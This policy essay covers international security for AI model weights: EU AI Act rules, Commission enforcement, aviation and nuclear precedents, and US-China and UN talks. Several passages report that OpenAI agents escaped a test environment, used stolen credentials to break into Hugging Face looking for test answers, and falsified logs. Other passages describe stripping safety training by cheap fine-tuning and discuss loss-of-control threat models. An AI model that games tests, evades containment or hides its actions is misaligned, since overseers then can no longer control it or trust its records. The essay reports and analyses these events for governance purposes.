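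Four years later, access was still a problem. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015) describes a follow-up GAO report, which found that American teams had not made security visits to 11 sites in more than 20 years. Together the sites held over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for the amount needed for a bomb, so the sites held enough for at least 28 bombs. The Department of Energy blamed "political challenges, including access to key sites", along with technical concerns.

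A host can promise to protect something without giving the supplier a right to check that protection. The supplier has the most power to get both before it delivers the goods. Afterwards, the host can put off a visit for years, and the supplier has to decide whether the matter is worth a quarrel with a friendly government. American chip deals with Gulf states will be easier to enforce if they spell out who may enter which data center and how often. The Commerce Department announced "rigorous" security requirements but did not specify these terms.

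### What EU law asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a compulsory outside review of weight security. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the European Commission, and applies in stages. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Belfield estimates that this would include GPT-4.

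Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify what level of cybersecurity is adequate or which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their defenses should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for states, the company's own insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do.

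This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The developer writes its own security goal, which must cover foreign intelligence services only if the developer should expect them as a threat. A regulator could reasonably argue that any company with a frontier model should expect foreign spies, but the Code does not require a particular RAND level. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if somebody has already published the weights of a more capable one.

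The Code's measures include an inventory of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, and checks on staff with access. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The list gives reviewers more to examine than the word "adequate" does, but they would still have to judge whether each developer's alternatives were as good.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on protecting weights. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 55 if they put a covered model on the European market, and must show in some other way that they comply.

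### Thirty questionnaires

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission's powers over models center on documents and testing and include nothing comparable to ICAO's regular visits to airports.

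The Commission used the new powers within weeks. By August 26, it had reportedly sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), which cites an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology and security.

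Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some. The article *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission confirmed recent talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, but did not say whether it had sent them formal requests. Europeans therefore cannot tell whether the two companies, which reportedly have not got past SL3, have had to answer in writing.

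In early September the requests were still a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A request gives the Commission information and may frighten a company into fixing faults before it replies, but by itself it does not show that any company's weights have become safer. The effect of the requests will depend mainly on what the Commission does when an answer is unsatisfactory.

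The European Commission's AI Office may also lack the staff to check whether an answer is true. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency can help them, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. But access to the model alone would not show how well Anthropic guards its weights.

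Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in early September for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight. Industry-led standards have the advantage of speed, because companies learn about new attacks early and can change their practices without amending a law. But a company should not be the only judge of whether its own security is adequate, and the Code already lets each signatory choose much of its own security goal.

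### Why anyone let the reviewers in

Governments accepted airport audits because they depended on each other's airports. A hijacker who boards a plane at a poorly secured airport can attack a city in another country. Each government also gained from the audits, since every other member had to admit auditors too. Airlines need permission to land abroad, so a government that lost other countries' trust could harm its own airlines.

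Most countries cannot make that exchange over model weights, because few have a frontier developer to open to review. Kenya can ask the United States and China to accept audits, but it has no comparable developer to offer in return. A smaller agreement between countries that have such developers would be more balanced, although it would depend on the most suspicious governments.

The United States and Russia needed other countries to tolerate their keeping smallpox stocks after the rest of the world had given theirs up, and they had to keep justifying this exception before the World Health Assembly. Nobody needs international permission to hold powerful model weights. States could create such a requirement by treaty, but they would first have to persuade the countries that already have the models.

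Buyers of American uranium accepted conditions because they wanted the uranium. Advanced chips give the United States similar power over importers such as the United Arab Emirates. The GAO findings suggest that the United States wastes this power if the contract leaves out a right of entry. Even a contract with that right would not open the supplier's own sites to inspection.

The EU can offer developers access to a large market. This is the most useful existing source of pressure for weight security, because it applies to American developers without the US government's consent. It has less effect on a model that a company uses only internally, and a developer could keep its best model out of Europe if compliance cost too much. A developer might plausibly do that if the EU demanded SL5, but it is much less likely to do so over SL3, which it should want anyway to protect an expensive asset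 from criminals.

Fear of a common enemy also helped in aviation, since hardly any government wanted terrorists to hijack planes. Governments have similar reasons to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists, which could support compulsory reviews up to about SL3. Reviews at SL4 and SL5 would have to test defenses against some of those governments' own spies.

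## Whether rival states want each other's weights protected

A government trying to steal a rival's AI model wants the rival to guard it badly. Nuclear security rarely involved this conflict of interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar program. The United States had enough uranium of its own and worried about who else might get Russia's. By contrast, a country behind in AI could gain a lot from a copy of the leader's weights.

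Whether rivals want each other's weights protected therefore depends on who might take them: criminals and terrorists, the rival itself, or the model.

### Terrorists, spies and runaway models

The United States and China have a clear common interest in stopping terrorists. A group that stole a model able to help design viruses could start an epidemic in both countries, and neither government could deter the group as it deters the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that even bitter rivals have little to gain if such groups get hold of advanced chips or weights. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.)

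Not every state shares even this interest. Some governments steal for themselves. North Korea, for example, has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Other governments may tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. An agency open to every state would include both kinds of government.

When a rival is the likely thief, the two states' interests conflict, and the country that is behind has the most to gain from theft. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He was explaining why talks on AI are difficult, but being close also makes stolen weights more useful, since a country far behind might lack the chips to run them. Joint custody is meant to weaken the motive to steal by giving rivals a share in the model.

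A model that copied itself out of its developer's systems would threaten every government, because none of them would control it. In July 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to contain its own agents. During an internal hacking test, the agents reached the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for answers to the test, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. None of the agents is known to have copied its own weights.

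Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing a Reuters report. That should worry anyone who plans to audit weight security, because auditors rely on access logs to find out who has accessed the weights. Limiting outgoing data helps stop a runaway model as well as a thief, so a government that wants a rival to contain its models has some reason to want that rival's weights well protected too.

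But a government that wants its rival to be careful may still take risks itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI race could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### The case for leaving rivals a way in

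*Superintelligence Strategy* does not recommend protecting weights from everyone. It argues that a state should fear a rival that is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate other countries. Since both outcomes threaten a state's survival, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threatened state to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly.

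"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It argues that this already describes relations between the AI powers, because large data centers are hard to defend. Burying one underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers or insiders could still get in.

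Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that runs from spying to war, with stealing weights on the second rung. The last column below adds an estimate of how much strong weight security would interfere with each rung.

| Step | Examples | Would strong weight security block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking staff devices | Partly |
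| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Largely |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants | Partly |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | No |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI | No |

Hendrycks and colleagues would secure weights against well-resourced terrorist organizations and against insiders who want to release a model on principle. They think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. Trying could take years and cause American companies to lose many of their Chinese researchers. A rival might also see the new defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance. On this point they cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that both remained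 vulnerable.

They also think that publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing the weights to a superpower. A rival government has cities and an economy to lose, while some people who could download a published model do not care about either.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage is more convincing than the role it gives to theft. Sabotage stops a project, but copying the weights leaves the owner with a working model. Theft prevents a monopoly only by giving a second government the model, and terrorists could then steal that government's copy. Deterrence by sabotage would still work if nobody could steal weights, provided that states could still disrupt training or shut down data centers.

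### Keeping terrorists out but not superpowers

An agency could serve the first aim without ending the second by requiring only SL3, which is aimed at criminals and insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues want roughly that level. The United States and China could both accept it and keep most of their ability to spy on each other. The agency would then be approving defenses that its most powerful members could get through, which would be awkward to explain in public but more useful than having no common minimum.

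The two aims may not stay separate. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect AI to let individuals carry out cyberattacks that only governments can manage today. Next year, a criminal group might be able to exploit a weakness that only a superpower can exploit now, and the agency would have to raise its standard to keep the same people out.

At SL5, the aims conflict. Strong protection would make covert theft and tampering much harder but would not stop missiles. A government that feared its rival was close to superintelligence would know less about the project and have fewer quiet ways to slow it down, so it might attack openly sooner. Supporters of SL5 can reply that poor security also makes a race more dangerous, because a country that expects to lose its lead to theft has less reason to give up some of that lead to be careful.

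Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using inspections to reduce the need for espionage. They say an AI system could examine code and commands on site and report only whether a data center was creating a dangerous new model. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the AI inspector.

They also suggest a cheaper way to discourage theft, which is for a company to announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it has. A military that planned to build a stolen model into its weapons would have to take the threat seriously, but a terrorist who needed the model for only a week might not.

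For now, the conflict over SL5 is mostly theoretical, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have not got past SL3.

### What a few months are worth

Protecting a model's weights is worth less if someone soon publishes a similar model. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. By these estimates, if a new model is stolen, anyone may be able to download a comparable one for free within months.

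A state would therefore do better to gain lasting access to a developer's systems and copy each new model as it appeared than to spend years and a billion dollars stealing one model. With that access, it might also find unreleased models more advanced than any public model.

Distillation may help to keep the lag short. In April, the White House accused China of large-scale distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights, so isolating a data center does not stop it. Gomes's list of defenses against extracting or distilling a model includes chips that keep weights hidden, watermarks, licensing rules and legal liability. The chips can stop someone from copying the weights, but a customer can still save the model's answers, so a developer has to look for suspicious customers. Stealing the weights still gets a thief more, because distillation copies only some of a model's ability.

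Supporters of strict security can answer that a few months matter most for the most dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that keeping models with such capabilities from terrorists is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. How much this helps depends on what defenders do with the time. A browser maker that updates its software often could fix many flaws in four months. Operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known flaws open for years or decades, and many viruses still have no cure.

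The delay would also last longer if developers agreed not to publish the most dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Under such a ban, good weight security could keep that ability away from terrorists for much longer than four months, because the protection would no longer end when the least cautious developer with a comparable model published its weights.

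### Who loses when models stay closed

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to open-weight models can make risks harder to see without reducing them. Most countries cannot train a frontier model. He cites research that found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. By another estimate, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China has about 15%. For other countries, downloading a model is often the only alternative to renting one from a foreign company.

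If governments restrict downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use unofficial copies, depend more on foreign cloud services, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. He gives three pieces of evidence that people get around restrictions:

- US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
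- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of which people can adapt and run on their own computers.

Keeping weights closed does not guarantee that a model's safety training survives. Researchers removed the safeguards of an open-weight model and a closed one by training them further on as few as ten examples. They trained the closed model through the developer's own paid service for less than 20 cents.

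The evidence shows that people evade controls, but not that controls make the world more dangerous overall. Employees' use of forbidden chatbots is weak evidence of how many terrorists would obtain a stolen frontier model. Gomes also focuses on publication, but a developer that wants to keep its weights private still has to protect them from thieves. He prefers building safeguards into chips, so that governments can check how people use powerful models without banning downloads.

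His argument does matter for an agency that wants broad membership. Countries without a frontier developer could easily support rules against theft. If the agency also tried to stop developers from publishing weights, some of these countries would see this as a way for rich countries to keep the best models to themselves. The agency could limit that objection by restricting publication only through a narrow ban, like the one on expert-virologist models.

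### What the UN has discussed

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its report to the General Assembly in September 2026. The report defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, a real system met all three that summer.

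The panel warned that although people eventually stopped the Hugging Face break-in, this did not guarantee that they could reliably control AI agents. It also questioned whether today's safeguards would work once agents could understand them and plan around them. According to Hindustan Times, the report calls for safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it. The newspaper's account mentions no recommendation on guarding weights, but these safeguards could include weight security, since it helps determine whether a model can escape its environment.

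On September 21, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed. It asks for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Biometric Update reports that neither the United States nor China signed. On September 26, Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed by November 23.

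The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for December 15, 2026, to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update's preview focuses on identifying AI agents, securing them and holding somebody accountable for what they do. It mentions in passing that nobody can recall weights once they leave a provider's control, but does not list protecting them among the proposals. A government could still raise weight security under the calls for common standards and verification.

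### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House set no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

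Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments have similar interests on both subjects, and stolen weights are one way such weapons capabilities could spread. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing models before release. He also warned that their interests would "not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

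Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

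Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI that same day but gave no details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes. At the summit, he had opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement.

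The two governments have not mentioned weight security in any of the terms they have announced. Cooperation on it could start with the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

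The theft of a dangerous model by criminals could meet the same test. An early warning would let the other country watch for attacks and prepare its hospitals and networks. But a government that gives this warning also admits that one of its leading developers has poor security, and it may not know who took the weights. If it suspects the other country, it will probably say nothing until its own investigators have finished.
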